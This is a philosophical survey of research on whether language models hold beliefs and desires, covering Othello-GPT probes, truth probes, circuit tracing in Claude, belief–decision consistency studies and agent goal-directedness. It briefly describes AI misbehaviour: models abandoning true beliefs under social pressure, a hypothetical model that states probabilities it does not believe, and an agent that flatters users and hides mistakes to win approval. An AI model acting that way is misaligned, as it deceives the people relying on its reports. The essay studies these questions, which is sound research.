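Othello-GPT can't update the board after each move, as a person following a list of moves would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Instead, it seems to use many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that earlier researchers found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on whose discs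 were on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. In one layer, short rules about the board accounted for most of the variation in the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% when a different pattern did. So these neurons help the network predict moves that their pattern makes legal. But the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

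The network also takes shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, it often predicted the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where its internal representation of the board became fully correct. It may not need the whole representation late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the representation still changed its moves at this stage, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

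Millière and Buckner report that findings like these led researchers to describe Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics" without a single consistent procedure for working out the board. The network could still have a single representation of the board, just as an election map is a single map even if it combines hundreds of separate counts. The interventions show that Othello-GPT's moves depend on the board it works out.

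A bigger problem for calling Othello-GPT's representation of the board a belief is that the model uses it for only one task. The version trained on random games lists legal moves and doesn't try to win, so it has no other goal for which it could use the same information.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks to play both ordinary Othello and a variant of it. In one variant, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Each network represented the board in much the same way for both games. The researchers could change a network's moves in a variant by adding the numbers that represent "mine" in ordinary Othello, and this worked almost as well as adding the variant's own numbers.

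They also found a circuit in the middle layers that tracks which game is being played. Changing its state switched the rules that the network applied to an opening that was legal in both games. This comes close to meeting the architecture view's criteria, since the network represents the board in the same way for both games and has a separate state that affects how it uses that representation. However, knowing which game is being played is different from having a desire.

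### Four standards for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a state inside a language model is like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Othello-GPT's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the network should know | Up to 99.6% of squares correct |
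| Coherence | It is consistent, whatever the wording, and covers statements joined by "and" or containing "not" | The network has no such statements, but different moves leading to the same position should give the same board |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works on different subjects | The method carries over to other versions of the game, but the network has only one subject |
| Use | The network relies on it in producing its output | Changing the board changes the moves |

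Language models are harder to assess because they deal with every subject. Researchers have looked for a single pattern of activations that marks statements as true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones quite well, but none of their statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned a property that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties would also be hard to separate from truth, such as being true *and* easy to check online.

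A later finding may explain the failure. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Bürger and colleagues found two patterns related to truth. One marks a statement as true or false however it is worded, and the other reverses if the statement is negative. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no reason to prefer one to the other, so it might add them together. If each contributes one point, it would get these totals:

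| Statement | General pattern | Pattern that reverses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe would get the first two right and do no better than chance on the others, though the general pattern alone would give the right answer for all four. The poor results from 2023 may therefore be due more to the probes than to the models. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that sufficiently large models represent truth in a way that carries over from one set of statements to another.

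Uniformity seems less important for belief than the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, and they require uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier to find. A bee might store the time of day and the location of nectar in quite different forms and still use both to decide when and where to fly.

Evidence on whether models use such records is still limited. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's record of whether a statement was true, and this changed whether the model labelled it true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test, in which a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers would change the model's record of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommended the newspaper,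 the record would affect its advice as well as how it labels the sentence.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models can fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as who composed a piece of music. The models could name the piece when given the composer, but not the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

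This follows naturally from how the models learn. If the composer's name always comes first in the training text, training adjusts the weights so that the name makes the title more likely, but nothing directly trains the model to produce the name from the title. If the same statement is in the prompt, however, the models can answer in both directions. A model can therefore combine information well within an instance while the knowledge in its weights remains tied to the order in which the model learned it, like the ants' knowledge of their outward path.

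Researchers have found a similar weakness by editing facts stored in the weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a few of a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model had one well-connected record of where the tower is, this edit should also change its answers about which country the tower is in and how to get there. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of edits in 2023 and found that they often changed a model's answer about the edited fact but not its answers about what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

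The editing results are weaker evidence than the one-way facts, because the editing method itself may have caused the failures. Ordinary learning changes weights throughout a network, whereas editing changes only a few and could easily miss connections that ordinary learning would have made.

These experiments used models that are now several years old. Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a way around the problem. A model asked for a particular woman's child could list well-known people, recall each one's mother, and look for a match. People do much the same when they search for an English word ending in "mt". The model can still recall the fact from its weights in only one direction, but once it has written the fact down, it can use it in the other.

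### Tests for a single model of the world

Keyon Vafa and colleagues look for gaps in what a network has learned that ordinary performance can hide. In 2024, they trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but they didn't reliably treat different routes to the same corner as leading to the same place, even though the same turns should be possible from there. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%. On a similar test of Othello, a network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games didn't. Random games include many positions that experts would avoid, which probably forces the network to learn the rules more generally.

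In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested what networks rely on when they learn a new task from a few examples. They took a network that could predict the orbits of planets very accurately and trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The law that best fitted its answers was nothing like Newton's, and that law changed with the set of solar systems they used. Networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves.

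This result is compatible with the probes reading almost every square correctly, though the two seem to conflict. A network may contain information and use it for the task it was trained on, but not use it when learning a different task. That counts against treating the information as a full belief, since we can usually put our beliefs to new uses.

A network can also combine many crude rules to produce an exact answer. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models, including Llama 3, do arithmetic without writing out any steps. They found that individual neurons make certain groups of answers more likely, and they found no general procedure for adding or subtracting. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might boost answers from 150 to 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers below 165, so 158 is the only answer that all three boost.

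This patchwork isn't a failure of integration, because the rules act together on one answer, which the model can use in the text it writes next. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds two numbers, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit, although the model describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

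### Facts and concepts that circuits share

The strongest evidence that circuits in a language model share information comes from the same research at Anthropic. Jack Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with components that do nearly the same job but are easier to interpret, then traced how the new components affected one another on particular prompts. Their states, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts.

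When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for a capital city to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently reached "Austin" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, although there was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

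The California experiment closely resembles the test of copying a robot's goal from one run to another. Changing the state produced the right capital, which wouldn't have happened if the researchers had copied only an instruction to say a particular city. The later part of the computation must therefore have used the feature as information about a state.

The researchers also found features that the model shares across languages. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that many of the same features are active for a concept whether the prompt is in English, French or Chinese, and that separate circuits then produce the words in the right language. For example, when asked for the opposite of "small" in any of these languages, the model uses the same features for smallness and for opposites. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym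 in all three languages. This would be hard to explain if each language had its own module that shared no information with the others.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts may not be typical. But even a few clear cases refute the claim that a language model's circuits can't share information. These cases are also compatible with the model being able to recall some facts in only one direction, because going from Dallas to Texas to Austin uses each fact in a direction that is common in ordinary text.

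### From features to beliefs and goals

We can find an active feature for war in a model without knowing whether the model believes that there is a war or is trying to start one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to read whole attitudes from a model's internal processes. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, we would still need to know whether it was a goal, a belief or something the model was supposing.

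Chalmers's long-term aim is for the thought log to record a system's most important attitudes as they change. The log would have to distinguish what is currently active, which is in the activations, from what the model could use later, which is in the weights. Like his quasi-beliefs, the attitudes in the log needn't require a mind, so an entry wouldn't by itself show that the system had a belief or desire in the fuller sense.

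Friedman and Duede think that methods like probing are too fragile to identify beliefs without evidence about behaviour in many contexts. They focus on the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A doctor might treat a patient as infectious until the test results arrive, without believing that he is. A state that recorded what the doctor accepts could be fairly coherent, apply to many subjects and guide her actions, so it could be mistaken for a belief. A probe would also struggle to detect beliefs that a model has only in some contexts.

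They want researchers to vary the model's instructions, tools and earlier conversation, and to study what it does. They compare the narrower approach to trying to discover flight by examining a feather. This is a good objection to relying on a probe alone. It is a weaker objection to interventions, because their results are changes in behaviour, though most interventions so far have used a narrow range of tasks.

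Behaviour alone wouldn't always be enough either. Suppose a model has moderate evidence that a mushroom is edible, and researchers tell it either that a mistake will lose a point in a quiz or that it will kill someone. In the second case, the model will probably advise against eating the mushroom, whether it has become less confident or is just being careful. Researchers therefore need to check whether its internal record of whether the mushroom is edible changes along with its advice. The record is a better candidate for a belief if it stays the same while the advice changes, and looks more like acceptance if it changes with the stakes.

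### When a patchwork counts as one system

A patchwork can have beliefs if its parts contribute to a state that different tasks can use. Othello-GPT's rules all help to produce one representation of the board, and the features for Texas can feed into whatever the model has to work out about Texas. Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect is similar in one respect, because trips in both directions use the same running total. The taxi network is a worse candidate. Its parts were consistent with each other on familiar journeys but not after a detour, so it may just have learned separate responses. An interpretationist should also doubt that it had a single set of beliefs about the streets, because attributing one to it would lead to wrong predictions about its turns.

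Researchers could find out which kind of patchwork a language model is by extending the earlier robot and battery test to cover what the model says as well as what the robot does. Suppose the model controlling the robot reads that a parcel is in the north warehouse. Before giving it a task, the researchers edit its activations to change the recorded location to the south warehouse. They should choose which activations to change by looking only at the model's answers to "Where is the parcel?" They should also change as few as possible, because copying all the activations from a run in which the model read "south" would be no different from giving it another text.

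| Task given after the change | If the circuits share a record | If only the question-answering circuit uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say where the parcel is | South | South |
| Say which warehouse is empty | North | South |
| Fetch the parcel | Goes south | Goes north |
| Keep the robot away from the parcel | Avoids the south | Avoids the north |

If only the first answer changes, the circuits aren't necessarily separate, because the model may have restored the old location from another part of the text, as Othello-GPT did with its discs. The researchers should then look for a second record that guides the robot and change only that one. If the robot goes south while the model's answer still places the parcel in the north, the model uses one record to answer questions and another to direct the robot.

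Researchers should repeat the experiment with a location that the model learned in training and that isn't in its current text. The one-way facts suggest that a model might well pass with a parcel it has just read about but fail with one whose location it has to recall from training.

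## Whether a language model's answers and decisions follow from one belief

Editing a model's activations is one way to find out whether the same record guides what it says and what it does. Another is to ask it about the same thing in many different ways and check whether its answers are consistent. The second approach bears on instability under rewording, which is one reason Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to credit language models with beliefs and desires. This instability is a problem for the architecture view as well as for interpretationists, because on the architecture view a belief has to guide behaviour, and a state that guides it under only one wording is a poor candidate.

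Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent. If so, a model's answers should be consistent within a conversation, but not necessarily between conversations. If a single agent is trying to please the user throughout, its answers should vary with what the user seems to want to hear. Neither explanation is needed where a model's answers to separate questions agree, and Smolin and Wilder tested how often they do.

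### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who the secret werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

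They asked 16 questions about each case. Three were about likelihood. The model answered one with a number between 0 and 1, one with a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing between five ranges. The other 13 required a yes-or-no decision. One of these left the standard up to the model, for example by asking only whether to screen the patient. The other 12 set the standard in three ways, at four levels each.

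| Act if the chance is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs | Right decision if the chance is 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 19 times as bad as a needless test | Act |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as bad | Act |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as bad | Act |
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Twice as bad | Don't act |

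Anyone who wants the best average result would make the same decision in all three versions in each row. At a 25% chance of winning, for example, the bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points, while the one that wins 2 or loses 1 is worth −0.25.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with one hidden number per case. They call it *z* and interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no question they assume that

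logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model acts, and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). β is positive, so a stronger belief makes the model more likely to act. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, so for a given β, α determines where the switch comes. A further assumption is that the probability the model states varies around z, which gives z the same scale as an ordinary probability.

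Suppose z is 0.25 and β is 5, and the model follows its instructions exactly. With a 20% threshold, the model should switch to acting at z = 0.2, so α is −5 × logit(0.2), or about 6.93. Since logit(0.25) is about −1.10, the right-hand side is 6.93 − 5.49 = 1.44, so the model acts 81% of the time. With a 33.3% threshold, α is about 3.47, the total is −2.03, and the model acts only 12% of the time. If β were 1, these figures would be 57% and 40%, and knowing z would help little in predicting what the model does.

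Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question, separately for each model and domain. Then, for each case they had set aside, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and predicted the others, such as all 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers.

### Strong models and weak ones

The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure of success was concordance. Among pairs of patients where a model recommended screening only one, concordance is the proportion in which the prediction gave that patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models also acted more often as z rose, but far less consistently, and they scored much lower.

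In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder had to predict answers to a kind of question they hadn't used to estimate α and β. They replaced the separate values for each question with a single pair and used the threshold in the instructions, τ, to set the switching point:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They estimated α and β from two of the three framings, such as thresholds and bets, and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, using two to predict decisions in the third, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked nearly all the pairs correctly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before.

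Weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, which could be a kind of risk aversion. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

A model's bets can depend on how likely it thinks an event is, even when it can seem not to believe its own estimate. Suppose it gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. If it would reliably take the same bet at 80%, its decision still depends on its estimate, but it requires too high a probability before betting. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

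For the best models, the one stated probability predicted decisions over 90% as well as all the other answers combined. It predicted the weak models' decisions much less well. Allowing two hidden numbers per case didn't improve the predictions, so there was no sign that the answers also depended on something separate, such as general caution.

Some of the weaker models' scores may be too high, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers. That left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra.

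### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Earlier work had found models acting against their stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models to forecast events from the prediction site Metaculus, then gave them an imaginary $100 to bet at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market says 50% should bet that it will happen. No model bet in line with its own forecasts more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more than half the time.

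Bad arithmetic doesn't fully explain this. In a warm-up, the models could bet on a fair coin when the market gave heads only a 25% chance. The best bet for maximising the logarithm of your money is a third of it on heads, and GPT-4o found that amount. The models saw the market's odds only when they came to bet, but that isn't a sufficient explanation either. Seeing market odds of 50% might sensibly lower a 70% forecast to 60%, which is still above the market's odds.

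When Pal and colleagues gave a model two different goals, to maximise its money or the logarithm of its money, it bet in the same direction about 90% of the time. So something fairly steady was guiding the bets, but it wasn't the confidence the researchers had measured.

In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they had been told would give the right answer. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the connection was only moderate, and for some models it disappeared under one way of measuring confidence. In a third experiment, a user told the models that their answer was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to abandon answers they had been unsure of, as they should be. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy was only weakly related to how consistently it acted on that confidence (the average correlation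 was 0.17).

Pal and colleagues measured a model's confidence in three ways: by the probabilities it assigned to possible replies, by asking it for a number, and by repeating a question and counting how often it gave the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, these measures agreed with the models' actions at 0.47, 0.36 and 0.61 respectively. The researchers accept that the confidence a model acts on may be different from all three measures. They also think that a model may not have a fixed confidence, and that both problems probably contribute to the imperfect agreement.

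Smolin and Wilder's method deals with the first problem by treating every answer as an imperfect measurement of z. But the two studies' results on bets still conflict, because Smolin and Wilder's strongest models took bets at roughly the odds their beliefs implied. This is probably partly because the studies used different models. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller models, and the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's later study also had trouble with bets. The task may matter too. Smolin and Wilder gave the model the evidence and told it to reason before answering, whereas a model forecasting world events has to supply the evidence itself and may draw on different considerations each time.

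Studies also conflict on whether models adjust their decisions to the severity of possible mistakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but don't become more careful when a wrong answer carries a severe penalty. If this were true of all models, it would be a serious problem for attributing beliefs to them, because a belief is supposed to lead to different actions when the stakes differ. But when Smolin and Wilder varied the penalty for a missed case from 2 to 19 times that for a false alarm, the strongest model's switching point moved roughly as it should.

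Studies of games have found mismatches too. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's stated belief and its chosen move can differ in a variant of chess with hidden information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a gap between belief and action, whether researchers used a probe to read the beliefs from the model's activations or the model wrote them out. But it defines the gap as a failure to turn available information into the best action. A poor player can know exactly where the opponent's pieces are and still choose a bad move, so this kind of gap may show a lack of skill rather than a lack of belief.

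### Decisions that contain more than the stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for taking a model's stated probability as the belief behind its decisions. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on four medical tasks. They asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations, and a model could decline to make a diagnosis.

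The first condition is that the stated probability should include everything the model uses to judge whether the patient is ill. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill, and only 10 of the rest, its decisions reflect something about the patients that the 30% leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the stronger models' decisions usually added little information. Using their decisions along with their stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% or 6%, compared with 15% for Llama.

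The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly met it, one clearly violated it, and the results for the other six were compatible with no steady movement.

The failures on the first condition are compatible with a single belief. If a model works out each patient's risk again in every conversation, and rounds it when asked for a number, the number will differ slightly from what it believes, so its decision will reflect some information that the number lacks. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation. When they repeated the test using z, which they inferred from all 16 answers, less than 5% of the possible dependence remained for highly capable models.

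Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a patient smokes, a 30% chance of disease if he does, and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The overall chance of disease must then be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%, so an overall estimate of 30% would be inconsistent with the other answers. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a standard statistical method did, and the models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do better on this one.

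Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, argue that models don't consistently treat evidence as probability theory requires. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities taken from separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. Stronger models mostly followed these rules within one dialogue, but that may be because a model can see its earlier answers and make later ones match. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) suggests that larger models revise their probabilities more consistently.

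Breaking the rules of probability isn't good evidence against having beliefs. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue about whether models have beliefs, the speaker protests that people's probabilities often break the rules too. A person could believe it will rain, take an umbrella and cancel a picnic, while giving percentages that don't add up to 100. The mismatches between a model's stated confidence and its actions are more relevant, because they suggest that the state it reports isn't the one that guides what it does.

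### Arguing a model out of an answer

Smolin and Wilder changed the question but did not argue against the answer. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to persuade models of five false claims: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models at first firmly rejected the claims. Over 20 turns, the researchers offered no evidence for them, but appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a model can know anything, and exploited the models' earlier concessions.

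They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, running each conversation five times. Every model eventually gave way, either accepting the false claim or openly suspending judgement. The older models typically took three to eight turns. One of them, GPT-4o, accepted that the Earth is flat and then said that ships recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but gave way after conceding that their confidence only reflected their training.

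Sokol and colleagues conclude that these weren't core beliefs, which are so central that their holder would reject a clever argument rather than give them up. They don't conclude that the models had no beliefs, or even that they had no core beliefs. They counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of the five runs, which is a demanding standard, and they didn't try the same conversations on people. But most people would presumably go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even if they couldn't answer a philosopher's argument that they didn't know it. When the models gave in, none of them kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

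A model might also have been playing along. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model could have been pretending without saying so. Researchers could check by giving the model a practical task later in the same conversation. After it agrees that the Earth is flat, they could give it the coordinates of Sydney and Santiago and ask for the shortest flight between them, without mentioning the Earth's shape. If it still used the geometry of a globe, only what it says would have changed. If it used a flat map, its new answer would also be guiding its actions and would look much more like a belief.

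These results don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's. A model could reach the same view of a patient however the question is worded, and still abandon it if someone kept arguing. That consistency may be enough for a doctor who wants to know a model's view of a patient, but not if the doctor is likely to push back.

### What sixteen consistent answers leave open

A hospital calculator could pass the kidney test almost perfectly. It would compute a risk from the patient's profile and compare it consistently with whichever threshold the user entered. But it could not answer questions about werewolves, and a mechanical description would predict everything it did, so an interpretationist could deny that it has beliefs. The strongest models differ from the calculator because the same simple relationship between belief and decision holds in domains as different as these.

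The test is also purely behavioural, so it can't show whether one inner state produces all the answers. A model could have a separate circuit for each of the 16 questions, and if every circuit calculated the same risk from the same profile, the answers would be just as consistent. A defender of the architecture view would want researchers to change the model's record of the risk and see whether all the answers changed. The models also wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and may have written down an estimate and then applied the rule in the question to it. The connection between belief and decision might therefore depend partly on the written text.

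The test also cannot detect a model that lies consistently. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing their tests shows only that a model behaves like some rational agent who holds the stated belief. A sophisticated enough model could state a probability it does not believe and make every decision fit it.

Another limitation is that each case involves a single yes-or-no unknown. A bee's belief that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive has parts that the bee can use separately, whereas z is a single number. Smolin and Wilder could extend the Werewolf test by asking about every player. If exactly two werewolves remain among six players, the six probabilities should add up to 2, and strong new evidence against one player should lower the total for the others. This would test whether the model combines its beliefs about different players, as well as whether each belief guides several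 decisions.

### What holds the belief

If a model gives an answer of 30% in one conversation and 50% in another, asking which it really believes assumes that both answers come from the same believer. Wilder lists several things that might be the believer: the model by itself, the model with a particular set of standing instructions, or the model with everything said in the conversation so far.

To compare these, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases per domain without asking them for a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each case, then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers on the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it continued. For example, one piece of reasoning about a Werewolf player might lead to answers around 30% and another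 to answers around 50%, with a similar amount of scatter around each.

In another experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. They could predict a model's decisions better from likelihood answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The same was true when they predicted likelihood answers from decisions. Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value. The weights seem to give a model a general tendency to rate one patient as riskier than another, while the reasoning in a particular instance determines much of its estimate for each patient.

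Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what holds a language model's beliefs. Chalmers favours something close to the instance, which lasts through a conversation even if different computers run different parts of it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, considers persona vectors, patterns in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Persona vectors suggest another candidate, the model while it has a particular persona. A persona could appear in thousands of conversations, and one conversation could contain several personas, so this candidate differs from the instance.

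Wilder asks whether a model that takes on very different personas is a platform for simulating several agents or a single underlying agent with beliefs of its own. If it is a platform, two personas can disagree without either being confused, but if it is a single agent, some of their disagreements may mean that its beliefs are incoherent.

Researchers could investigate this by adding a level to Smolin and Wilder's experiment. They would give the model several personas, collect several pieces of reasoning from each, and ask for several answers after each piece. They should include decisions whose success depends on the facts, such as which patients to test when there are kits for only a few, to make it harder for the model to just play a role. If a gloomy persona and a cheerful one give different probabilities but test the same patients, they probably share beliefs and differ in how they talk.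 If they consistently test different patients, it makes more sense to attribute the beliefs to the personas.

Whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single instance may also depend on the belief. Almost every instance of a model will say that Paris is the capital of France, and act on it, so we can attribute that belief to the model as a whole. An opinion about a patient that one instance has just read about belongs more naturally to that instance.

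This weakens Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that unstable answers may be evidence of lying. If one instance answers 30% and another answers 50%, each may be reporting the view it reached and acting on it. To show that one is lying, researchers would need to find that its answer doesn't fit its decisions in the same conversation.

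## Whether AI systems have stable desires of their own

An instance can hold an opinion about a patient that no other instance shares, and it can also have its own goal. If a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train from Leeds to Paris, the agent may search several sites, notice that two separate tickets cost less, and try again when a page fails to load. This may be enough for a desire on a dispositional account, which is concerned with what a state does and not where it came from. But the user supplied the goal, and the agent has it only until the task ends.

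Training also leaves tendencies that appear in every conversation. The agent might thank every user because raters liked polite answers. This could be just a habit, in which case the agent wouldn't try anything else if it couldn't thank users. A model has a stable desire of its own only if it pursues the same thing in many situations, including ones where nobody asked for it, and finds new ways to get it when the usual way fails. An agent that wanted approval, for example, might flatter one user and hide a mistake from another.

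### Three doubts about agents

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to hesitate before attributing beliefs and desires to AI agents. One is that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt. But animals didn't choose their goals either. Evolution made rats like sugar, and nobody thinks this makes their liking for it less real. A more important difference is that an agent may lose its goal as soon as someone deletes a sentence from its prompt, whereas a rat still likes sugar after the experiment ends.

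Another doubt is that agents start each session with no memory of the last one. Developers can add memory, for example by having an agent keep notes to read in the next session. That would let it build up beliefs, but a goal that survived only in the notes would be much like one in a prompt. Desires may not need this kind of memory, though. Someone who can't form new memories can still like coffee, and a model's weights could similarly hold a lasting desire.

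Their third doubt, which draws on work by Raphaël Millière, is that an agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies. Its original training, its later training, its standing instructions and the user's request all affect what it does, with no clear order of priority. People have conflicting desires too, so conflict alone doesn't show that an agent has none. Whether it has desires depends on whether it can find new ways to act on each tendency and whether it settles conflicts between them consistently.

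### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a goal from the prompt competed with a tendency from training. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map did not detectably change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

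The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The fact that nobody had asked for the key doesn't show that the model wanted it. The key had only a weak effect, since about 97% of the model's moves in the maze without a door were still the best available. To test for a desire, researchers could put the useless key behind an obstacle that the model has to learn to remove. A model that wanted the key should make the effort, while one with a habit of moving towards visible keys might just bump into the obstacle.

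An agent can also fail to reach its goal because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover the model's map of the grid from its activations. The probes classified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the recovered map, so many errors may reflect false beliefs rather than a weak desire to reach the goal.

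This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an inaccurate map will sometimes favour a wrong move by chance. The researchers also copied in activations from runs where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they copied every layer at once, which is much like giving the model another map or another answer. They therefore haven't shown that the model uses the map the probes recover to choose its moves.

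### What models choose when nobody sets a goal

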